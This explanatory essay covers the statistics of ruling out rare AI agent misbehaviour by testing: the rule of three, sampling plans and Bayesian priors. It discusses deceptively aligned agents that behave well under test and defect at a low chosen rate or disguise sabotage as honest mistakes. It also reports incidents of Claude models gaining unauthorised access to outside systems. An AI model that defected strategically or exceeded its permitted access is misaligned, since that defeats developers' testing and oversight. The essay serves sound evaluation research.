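# Agents that misbehave rarely or at random, and how many tests it takes to rule them out

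## What does it mean to exclude rare misbehaviour by testing?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as writing code or sending messages. Before releasing one, a developer runs it on a set of test tasks and looks for harmful behaviour. The agent nearly always handles far fewer tasks in testing than it does after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries and that deployed models receive billions a day. If an agent does something harmful once in a million tasks, testing will probably miss it, but users will probably encounter it. Factory inspectors and software reliability engineers faced the same problem long before AI, and much of the mathematics comes from their fields.

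Suppose a developer tests an agent on 10,000 tasks, sees nothing wrong, and deploys it on 10 million tasks of the same kind. On average, the agent deliberately does harm in one task per million. Each task in the test is a *trial*, meaning a task or decision in which the agent could misbehave and the tester checks the result. A *defection* is a deliberate harmful act by an agent that otherwise behaves as intended, and the *defection rate*, p, is the probability that the agent defects in a given trial, here 0.000001. "Failure" and "failure rate" are better terms when intent does not matter. The *test size*, n, is the number of trials the tester examines before deployment (10,000), and the *deployment volume*, N, is the number of comparable tasks the agent will do once deployed (10 million). A test gives a *clean record* if the tester sees no failures.

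### The coin-toss model

The standard calculation treats every trial as a toss of the same very lopsided coin. That takes two assumptions: the probability of a failure is the same in every trial, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the outcome of any other. The agent then gets through one trial without defecting with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)², and through the whole test with probability

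(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

The approximation comes from expanding the logarithm as ln(1 − p) = −p − p²/2 − p³/3 − …. When p is tiny, the terms after the first are negligible, so n·ln(1 − p) is very nearly −np. The relative error is about np²/2, which is five parts in a billion in the example.

In the example np is 0.01, so the test comes out clean with probability e^(−0.01), or about 99.0%. In deployment Np is 10, so the developer should expect ten defections on average. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−10), or about 99.995%, and the actual count would fall between 4 and 17 in roughly 97 deployments out of 100.

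The expected number of failures is easily confused with the chance of at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that answers a million queries a day (n) and has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of producing a harmful output each time. A footnote approximates the chance of at least one harmful output, 1 − (1 − p)^n, as np, which equals 1 here. The approximation is accurate only when np is well below 1. In this example, the model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

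Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, apply the coin-toss model to an AI coding assistant that may plant security holes. The assistant defects with a fixed probability of 1%, and the company tests it 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times. Such an assistant would pass with a probability of about 1 in 23,000. The test in the running example is ten times larger but nearly useless, because the expected number of defections during testing, np, is only 0.01 for the agent that defects once in a million, compared with 10 for the coding assistant. Kovařík and colleagues call the argument from such tests the naïve case for safety, because it takes the agent's defection rate as given, and an agent trying to pass could choose a lower one.

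### Accidents, triggers and random choice

A failure rate of one in a million can have quite different causes. The failures can be accidents, which happen because the agent lacks skill, has a bug, or makes an unlucky random choice. (Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same input can give different outputs on different runs.) The misbehaviour can also depend on a *trigger*, a rare feature of the situation that brings it on, with the agent harmless otherwise. Or the agent can choose at random when to misbehave, because defection would serve its aims but it cannot tell a test from real use, so it takes the risk only occasionally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a gamble of this kind.

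An ordinary test can fail to distinguish random misbehaviour, misbehaviour on rare inputs and honest bugs. One agent might defect with probability one in a million on every input, while another always defects on one input in a million and never on the rest. If the tester draws 10,000 fresh inputs at random and runs each once, each agent has a 99.0% chance of producing a clean record. Any other pattern of passes and failures also has the same probability for both agents. An honest bug that occurred once in a million runs would give the same probabilities.

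Jones and colleagues use the term *elicitation probability* for the probability that a model produces a given behaviour when sampled repeatedly on the same input. The overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all the inputs the agent might receive. Running each input once helps estimate that average but shows almost nothing about how much the probabilities vary between inputs. For a known list of n inputs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of input i. When all the probabilities are equal, this is the coin-toss formula.

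Running each input many times shows how failures are spread across inputs. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 inputs 10,000 times each, for 10 million runs in total. The agent with the constant rate will fail about ten times, on about ten different inputs. The agent with the trigger will not fail at all with probability 99.9%, because the 1,000 inputs most likely do not include a triggering one. If they do include one, the agent will fail on all 10,000 runs of that input. Both agents average ten failures, but their test records will look very different. The drawback of repeating inputs is that the tester covers fewer of them. If the tester had used 10 million different inputs, about ten would have set off the trigger.

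Angell and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from five openly available language models to 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When they took one answer per question, with the model always choosing the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers per question with randomness switched on, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model graded the answers, and with this many samples, even rare grading mistakes matter. If a grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers on average, those mistakes alone would make about 63% of the questions appear to have received a harmful answer. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the grader is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but the exact percentages still deserve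 some caution.

Repeating the same prompts adds little to an estimate of the overall failure rate, but it helps a tester find which prompts can fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares 5 runs per prompt with 150 on a safety benchmark. For a Qwen-family model, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, as expected, going from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts with at least one observed failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. For a Gemma model, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

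A failure can be extremely rare overall but common in the situation that triggers it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents comprised seven runs, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad, which puts the rate at about one run in 69 million. Yet in a simulated re-creation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The overall rate is so low mostly because models were rarely in that situation.

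Anthropic also re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts after editing the evidence they saw, which can show what a behaviour depends on. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when there were added clues that it was unauthorised. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous. A third model, for internal research, had broken off its attack in the original run but carried on in most of the re-runs, so the original result was less reassuring than it looked. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, so misbehaviour can have a trigger without a hidden agenda.

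### The deceptively aligned agent

Repeated runs are much less useful for telling an accident from a random choice, since both can give every input the same low and steady elicitation probability. The two differ in what the agent is trying to achieve. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls a system *deceptively aligned* if it is malign and pretends to be benign. Its example is an engineering assistant that avoids suggesting a doomsday device during training but looks for a chance to suggest one once the harm would be real.

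*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which introduced the term "deceptive alignment" and this use of "defection", explains why an agent might behave this way. Training modifies a system that scores badly. If the system has an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, modification threatens that objective. If such a system also understands what its trainers reward and expects the threat of modification to end eventually, it has a reason to do what they reward until then.

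Such an agent could still misbehave in a test on rare occasions, or at a low rate throughout. The Alignment Research Center points out that even an agent that is very good at recognising tests will probably sometimes misjudge whether it is being tested. It adds that an agent that can't recognise tests could misbehave with a constant probability, low enough to get through training but high enough to lead to a catastrophe eventually, because agents typically spend more time in use than in training. The agent in the running example is of this second kind.

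The Alignment Research Center thinks a catastrophic act can often reveal that an agent intended it. It argues that such acts are so complex that no system would carry one out by chance, so any noticeable rate of them points to intent. This argument is persuasive for a doomsday device but much weaker for a security hole in a program, since honest programmers often leave those too. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a strategic agent may prefer exactly the misbehaviour that could pass for an honest mistake.

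A test has to allow for deceptive alignment, but we shouldn't assume that every model is deceptively aligned. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, which is a different problem from deceptive alignment.

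The seriousness of ten defections in 10 million tasks depends on what the agent does when it defects. Ten botched spreadsheets would be an excellent record. The Alignment Research Center reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth, and does not count a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. For catastrophic behaviour, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one occurrence, not the average number. In the running example, that chance is 99.995%. Direct sampling may be hopeless here because billions of samples can easily contain no catastrophe. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) therefore explores ways to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling to measure.

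### Why "exclude" never means "show to be zero"

"Must never occur" is a standard that no clean record can establish. Whatever the test size, (1 − p)^n is above zero for every failure rate short of 100%, so an agent with a non-zero rate always has some chance of passing. With 10,000 trials that chance is tiny for some rates and close to certainty for others:

| Defection rate | Chance of a clean record in 10,000 trials | Expected defections in 10 million tasks | Chance of at least one |
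|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% | 10,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% | 100 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.0% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

A clean test record is strong evidence against a misbehaviour rate of 1 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would almost never produce one. It is hardly any evidence against a rate of 1 in a million, because an agent with that rate would pass every test with probability 99.0%, compared with 100% for a perfectly safe agent.

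Excluding misbehaviour by testing means excluding rates of misbehaviour above a stated level, at a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, that level is the rate at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of getting through all the trials without misbehaving. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. For 10,000 clean trials, the level is about 3 in 10,000, by a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. An agent that misbehaved at that rate would do so about 3,000 times in 10 million tasks.

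## How many clean trials bound a failure rate?

The rule of three takes only a few lines to derive. It gives the *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test record at a stated confidence level. For a clean record and 95% confidence, that is the rate at which the coin-toss formula puts the chance of a clean record at exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

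n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 2.996 and

p ≈ 3/n.

The round number is a coincidence. It comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which happens to be almost exactly 3.

Solving the first equation without the approximation gives the exact bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 10,000 clean trials this is 2.995 in 10,000, almost the same as the shortcut's 3 in 10,000. The shortcut overstates the bound more in very small tests. Browne and Eddings (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, put the excess at 7.8% for 20 trials and at 20% or more for fewer than nine. Browne suggested 3/(n + 1.7) as a better shortcut, partly because few people outside statistics know the exact formula. Browne's letter gave the exact formula incorrectly, with 0.95 in place of 0.05, and the published reply noted that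 the error supported this point.

For any other confidence level C, the same steps lead to

p ≈ −ln(1 − C)/n,

which is 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. To find the number of clean trials needed to exclude a given rate, we solve for n instead, which gives n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p), rounded up:

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed at 99% confidence |
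|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of clean trials needed by only 2.3, while ruling out a failure rate ten times lower multiplies it by ten.

Rivest (2006) derives the rule for checking election results in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* and gives an easy way to remember it. The auditor should examine enough precincts to find at least three corrupted ones on average if fraud were at the level worth catching. The audit would then find at least one about 95% of the time. Raising that to 99% requires an average of 4.6 corrupted precincts, which Rivest rounds up to a "Rule of Five".

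Rivest also points out that the sample size needed does not depend on how much there is to sample from. If a known fraction of the grains in well-mixed sand are black, a handful is as likely to contain a black grain whether it comes from a bucket or a beach. (Somewhat fewer checks are enough when there are few items and none is checked twice.) Likewise, 10,000 clean trials give the same bound on an agent's failure rate whether the agent goes on to do a thousand tasks or a billion.

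In the running example, the developer's bound of 3 in 10,000 is 300 times the agent's true rate. The developer would need about 3 million clean trials to bring the bound down to the true rate, and an agent with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing that many trials without a failure.

Public safety tests for language models use far fewer than 10,000 trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven are large enough for a clean record to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, but none is large enough to exclude 1 in 1,000. A model that failed at that lower rate would have a 59.4% chance of completing AdvBench's 520 harmful requests without a failure, and a 73.1% chance of completing StrongREJECT's 313. Kaur recommends that developers publish the bound (for a clean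 run of AdvBench, 0.57%, or about 1 in 174) instead of reporting that they saw no harmful outputs. Developers already have the numbers they need to calculate it.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that, whatever an agent's true failure rate, a tester who calculates the bound this way has at most a 5% chance of getting a figure below that rate.

A 95% confidence bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that a particular agent's failure rate is below it. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 agents on 10,000 tasks each, and all of them have a failure rate of 4 in 10,000. About 18 will produce a clean record, and for each of those the developer will calculate a bound of 3 in 10,000. Those 18 errors in 1,000 are well within the 5% that the method allows, but the bound is wrong for every agent with a clean record. The probability that such an agent is safe depends partly on what the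 tester had reason to believe before the test, which the calculation leaves out.

Eddings, the other letter writer in the 2002 exchange, interprets the 95% bound without imagining many repetitions of the test. A clean record is most probable if the failure rate is zero, and the higher the rate, the worse it explains the record. The bound is the rate at which a clean record would be one-twentieth as probable as it would be at a rate of zero.

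The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, because it shrinks as clean trials accumulate even though the agent stays the same. For the agent in the running example, 1,000 clean trials would give a bound of 3 in 1,000, and 10,000 would give 3 in 10,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain to surgeons that a small series of operations with no adverse events has a higher upper limit than a large one, but that this does not make the operation more dangerous.

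A bound is most useful when the tester has decided beforehand how low it needs to be. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, describes checking an evaluator for false alarms on 20 components in a control condition. The evaluator raised none, which gives an exact upper bound of 13.9% on its false-alarm rate. The researchers had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, so the evaluator passed. They add that this doesn't show that the evaluator never raises false alarms, and that it guarantees nothing about kinds of component that were not in the sample.

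### Tests with failures

A test that turns up a failure or two still gives an upper bound, though a higher one. The bound is now the rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures *or fewer* is 5%. With a low failure rate and many trials, the chance of seeing at most one failure is very nearly

e^(−np)(1 + np).

This equals 0.05 when np is 4.74, so the bound after one failure is about 4.7/n. For two failures, the expression in brackets gains the term (np)²/2, and the bound is about 6.3/n. After three failures it is about 7.8/n. These figures approximate the upper end of the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval. In a test of 10,000 trials, the bound is 3.0 in 10,000 after no failures, 4.7 after one and 6.3 after two.

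One failure raises the bound by more than half, but as failures accumulate, the bound shrinks relative to the observed rate. It is 4.7 times the observed rate after one failure and 1.7 times after ten.

Failures also make it possible to calculate a useful lower bound on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval to a language model's outputs at two settings of the model's randomness. The lower bound was zero, and so uninformative, at the setting that produced no harmful samples, but it was above zero at the setting that produced four. The paper treats this dependence on observed failures as a serious limitation, because finding any takes an enormous number of samples when failures are rare.

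A lower bound can mislead too. The agent in the running example has about a 1% chance of defecting during the 10,000 trials. If it defects once, the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 5 in a million, five times the agent's true rate. This would be one of the few cases where the method gives a wrong answer.

Published intervals are often two-sided, which raises the upper bound slightly. Kaur cites the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. A two-sided interval splits its 5% error between the ends, so its upper end is a 97.5% bound. For a clean record, that bound is 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Statistical software often reports the two-sided version, so testers should say which one they used. They should also say what they counted.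 Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but reported the number of prompts, so the interval bounds the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, not the share of responses that are harmful.

### Good systems that fail the test

DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, written for the US Defense Department's weapons testers, calls the chance of accepting a bad system *consumer risk* and the chance of rejecting a good one *producer risk*. The upper confidence bound controls only consumer risk.

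A zero-failure rule has a high producer risk, which is the chance of rejecting an agent that meets the required limit. Suppose a developer will release an agent only if it completes 2,995 trials without a failure, enough to exclude failure rates of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would fail 0.3 times on average during the test. Its chance of having no failures is e^(−0.3), or 74%, so the developer would reject about a quarter of such agents. An agent with half the permitted rate would pass only 22% of the time.

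An agent has at least a 95% chance of passing only if its expected number of failures is at most −ln(0.95), or 0.051. An agent at the limit has an expected 2.996 failures, about 58 times as many. A developer can therefore be reasonably sure that an agent will pass only if its failure rate is no more than about 1/58 of the limit, or 1 in 58,000.

The remedy is a larger test that allows a few failures. A plan of this kind has two numbers, the sample size and the number of failures allowed. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* explains that the tester can find both by choosing two points on the *operating characteristic curve*, which plots the chance of passing against the true failure rate. One point fixes the consumer risk and the other the producer risk. In the plans below, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks always has a 5% chance of passing:

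| Failures allowed | Trials needed (approximate) | Chance of passing with a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Failure rate that gives a 95% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 1 in 58,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 92% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% | 1 in 7,700 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 99% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 9 | 15,700 | over 99.9% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 22 | 31,400 | over 99.9% | 1 in 2,000 |

The first allowed failure reduces the margin most, from 58-fold to 13-fold, and makes the test a little under 60% longer. Reducing the margin further takes many more trials. Reliability engineers call this margin the *discrimination ratio*. According to a manual from SaRS, the UK's Safety and Reliability Society, practicable test plans usually have a ratio between 1.5 and 3, most often 2. A ratio of 2 with both risks at 5% takes about ten times as many trials as the zero-failure test.

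Factory inspection works the same way. A textbook chapter, *Attribute Sampling Plans*, describes a buyer who inspects 134 items from a batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. Batches with 1% defective items pass 96.6% of the time, and batches with 5% pass 7.8% of the time. If the buyer inspected about 50 items and accepted no defects, batches with 5% defective items would still pass about 8% of the time, but batches with 1% would pass only about 60% of the time.

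The buyer can also split the inspection into two stages. In the chapter's version, they inspect 88 items, accept the batch if at most one is defective and reject it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, they inspect another 88 and accept the batch if the two stages together turn up at most four defects. Good batches pass 98.1% of the time and bad ones 7.8%. The buyer inspects fewer items on average than in the single-stage plan, because most good batches need only the first stage. The buyer must fix these rules before starting, since adding a second stage after a disappointing first one would change the risks.

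More trials do not always help, because some end before anyone can tell whether they would have turned out harmful. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on certifying changes to AI agents, proves that with too many such runs, no procedure can be both valid (rarely certifying a harmful agent) and powerful (usually certifying a good one), however many runs the tester adds. The finished runs would look the same whether the agent's behaviour in the missing parts was good or bad.

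Whether a test should allow any failures depends on what the failures are. Tolerating three mistakes in 7,800 tasks is sensible if the agent sometimes formats a spreadsheet badly, but harder to defend if the mistakes are defections. A developer who catches an agent deliberately planting a security hole has good reason to distrust it, even if it happened only once. For defections, the producer risk that matters comes mostly from mistakes in review. If reviewers wrongly flag one harmless task in 20,000, a safe agent will fail a zero-failure test of 10,000 tasks about 39% of the time. Developers can avoid most of these false failures by examining every flagged task closely before they count it.

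### Medical origins and criticism

Industrial statisticians were drawing up sampling tables in the 1930s, but doctors made the rule of three well known. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples of a *zero numerator* included a surgeon with a perfect record so far and an airline that had never had a fatality. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) explains that doctors needed a separate rule because the usual approximate formulas for confidence intervals do not work when no events have occurred. The best-known formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that the risk is certainly zero.

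One of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples concerns a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make tissue show up on a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, its risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. Even if the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Ruling out a risk as high as the old agent's would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

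Eypasch and colleagues brought the rule to surgeons in 1995, during a boom in keyhole surgery. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call keyhole surgery "the method of choice" for appendicitis based on a single series. Two years later, Jovanovic and Levy examined the rule's derivation in *The American Statistician* and gave a Bayesian version, 3/(n + 1), which is practically the same unless n is small.

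The main criticism is that people use the bound for purposes it doesn't suit. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders. About 13,000 babies had been screened before her, and all had correctly tested negative. The problem was to estimate how likely she was to have the disorder, which affects about one baby in 250,000.

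The chance that she had the disorder depends on how often the test gives a false positive. It is below 2% with the rule-of-three figure of 3 in 13,000, and 100% with a false-positive rate of zero. Winkler and colleagues estimated it at 5.3%, drawing on expert opinion about the test as well as the record. The high figure for false positives made the illness look unlikely, so using it was risky even though it seems cautious. An AI developer could make the same mistake by using an upper bound on reviewers' false alarms to calculate how likely it is that a flagged action was a real defection.

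It is also hard to compare failure rates when no failures have been observed. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson consider a hospital that changes its sepsis treatment and then sees no avoidable deaths in 50 patients. Nationally, about one sepsis case in 100 is an avoidable death. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, from which the hospital can learn very little about whether the change helped. They propose estimating the risk as 2/(5n) when there are no events and as the observed proportion otherwise. For the sepsis patients this gives 0.8%, slightly better than the national figure. The formula approximates a method from Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, which chooses the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error.

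A single best estimate can make weak evidence look like an improvement, though it is easier to compare than a worst case. If the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had a 60% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths in 50 patients. In general, the proposed estimate falls below a known rate once the clean record is long enough that 0.4 events would be expected at that rate, and an unchanged risk would produce such a record two times out of three. The rule of three is unhelpful in this example because 50 patients are too few to show an improvement. Comparing two rates takes far more data than bounding one. By Kaur's calculation, 299 clean prompts are enough to exclude a failure rate of 1%, but a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved that rate needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

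Quigley and colleagues also object that pessimism builds up when people combine several bounds, and this objection is easier to accept. Suppose a developer checks the same 10,000 tasks for ten kinds of misbehaviour and finds none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 for misbehaviour of any kind. It gives the same bound for each kind separately, so adding the ten bounds gives 3 in 1,000. The sum overstates the limit tenfold because it assumes that the developer was as unlucky as the 5% allows for all ten kinds at once.

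## How much should a clean record change one's mind?

A developer whose agent has a clean record usually wants to know how likely the agent is to be safe. That depends partly on how likely it was to be dangerous before testing, which an upper confidence bound ignores. Suppose one developer's training method produces a safe agent nine times out of ten, and a rival's method only once in ten. If both see 10,000 clean trials, both will calculate a bound of 3 in 10,000, but the rival has much less reason to trust its agent.

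A Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior*, which gives each possible failure rate a probability before the test. The tester then multiplies each probability by the chance that an agent with that rate would have produced the test record, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The new probabilities are the *posterior*. After n tests without a failure, the multiplier for a failure rate p is (1 − p)^n, so rates well above 1/n lose nearly all their probability and rates well below 1/n lose hardly any.

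Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer this approach for safety-critical software. It gives a probability for the event people care about, such as a failure in the next year, whereas a confidence statement refers to imaginary repeated experiments. The drawback is that someone must choose the prior. In AI research, a "prior" is often the beliefs a designer builds into an agent, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that an analysis of whether an agent could cause a catastrophe should use the designer's own uncertainty, or a third party's.

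### The rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1),

and the chance of n + N in a row is 1/(n + N + 1). Dividing the chance of the longer run by the chance of the shorter one gives the probability that the next N trials will be clean when the first n were:

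(n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

For a single further trial, this probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's *rule of succession*. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He reckoned that history went back 1,826,213 days and put the odds that the sun would rise again the next day at 1,826,214 to 1 (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*).

In the running example, the rule implies that the developer should be 99.99% sure that the next task will go well. The probability that all 10 million tasks in the deployment will go well is only 10,001/10,010,001, or about 0.1%. The developer should also expect about 1,000 defections, 100 times the agent's true average of 10, because most of the rates that could easily have produced the clean record are far higher than one in a million.

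Littlewood and Strigini obtain nearly the same formula for software that runs continuously. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and every failure rate was equally likely at the start, its chance of running for a further time t without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of failing in its next year of running.

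Under the same prior, the chance of at least k failures in a second run as long as a clean first one is about 1 in 2^k. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) uses results like this to correct a common misreading of the rule of three, that a second run of the same size will have at most three failures with 95% confidence. The rule limits the average number of failures, and the actual number can be higher by chance. The probability of three or fewer is 93.75%, so the paper suggests a "Rule of Four" instead.

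A uniform prior gives even odds that an agent fails at more than half of its tasks, and few people who test a system know so little about it. The Victorian mathematician Augustus De Morgan called the probabilities given by the rule of succession "merely minima", which other knowledge could raise (quoted in Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). Laplace also recognised that the rule did not apply when background knowledge suggested a general law.

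Littlewood and Strigini show how much a conclusion drawn from testing can depend on prior knowledge. In one of their examples, a system is required to have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it is tested for 1,000 hours. After a test with no failures, an observer is 50% sure that the system will last a million hours, but only because they were 45.8% sure before the test, which added just 4.2 percentage points.

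### An agent that either defects or never does

A uniform prior suits a strategic agent badly. It gives rates below one in a million a total probability of only one in a million, although an agent trying to pass a test might well choose a rate in that range. A simpler prior allows two possibilities: the agent never defects, or it defects at a rate p. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds of a defecting agent after n clean trials = odds before × (1 − p)^n ≈ odds before × e^(−np).

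Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is the defecting kind, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then sees 1,000 clean trials. If such an agent would defect once in 1,000 tasks, the odds shrink to 0.37 of what they were and the probability falls to 3.9%. If it would defect once in a million, the odds shrink to 0.999 of what they were and the probability stays at 10.0%. Other rates and test sizes follow the same pattern:

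| Rate at which a defecting agent would defect | Probability of a defecting agent after 1,000 clean trials | After 10,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.0005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | 3.9% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9% | 9.1% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10.0% | 9.9% | 3.9% |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) measures the evidence in a clean trial by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is −ln(1 − p), or about p when the misbehavior rate p is small. Evidence from separate trials adds up, so n clean trials supply about np units. Against a rate of one in a million, 10,000 clean trials supply 0.01 units, which lowers the odds that the agent misbehaves at that rate by 1%. Lowering the odds by a factor of 20 takes 3 units, the same 3 as in the rule of three. Clean trials therefore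 provide almost no evidence against rates far below 1/n.

The developer in the running example should be nearly as worried after the test as before it. With a 10% prior and a suspected rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one defection during deployment is 9.9%. Laplace's rule gives 99.9% for the same test record. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only because of the prior.

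Assuming the worst about p can make the result less cautious, because the more often a dangerous agent is assumed to misbehave, the more reassuring a clean record becomes. If the developer assumes that a defecting agent defects in 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean trials cut the probability that the agent is a defecting one from 10% to 0.0005%. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that in the extreme case, where a faulty system is assumed to fail every time, a single success proves that the system has no faults.

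### Informative and conservative priors

When a test turns up plenty of failures, the choice of prior usually matters little. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses repeated queries to estimate how reliably models behave on each prompt. On MT-Bench, a benchmark for comparing chatbots, one model won on 41 of 80 prompts in a single run, but it won more than three quarters of the time on only 23 of them. Repetition can settle such questions because both outcomes keep occurring. A clean record contains no failures, so an estimate of the failure rate depends more heavily on the prior.

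Statisticians have proposed several priors to represent ignorance, and Winkler and colleagues show that these give very different results when there are no failures. For the new contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, the 95% upper limit on the risk ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior. Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior, partly because it is one of only two common choices that agree with the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues conclude that the analyst should stop pretending to know nothing and use an *informative* prior, one that includes what people already know.

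The prior for the contrast agent is a beta distribution, a standard type of curve, fitted to two assumptions. The average risk is 0.15%, the known risk of the old product, and there is a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure and lower than the old product's known risk.

Most of that conclusion comes from the shape of the curve rather than from the 167 patients. The fitted prior gives better than even odds that the new product's risk is below one in 500 million, which nobody in the example claimed to know. A convenient formula, fitted to two reasonable judgements about the average and the upper end, produced a very strong belief about the lower end. With a strategic agent, the danger lies in those low rates, so a developer who uses an informative prior should check what it implies about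 rates of one in a million before relying on the result.

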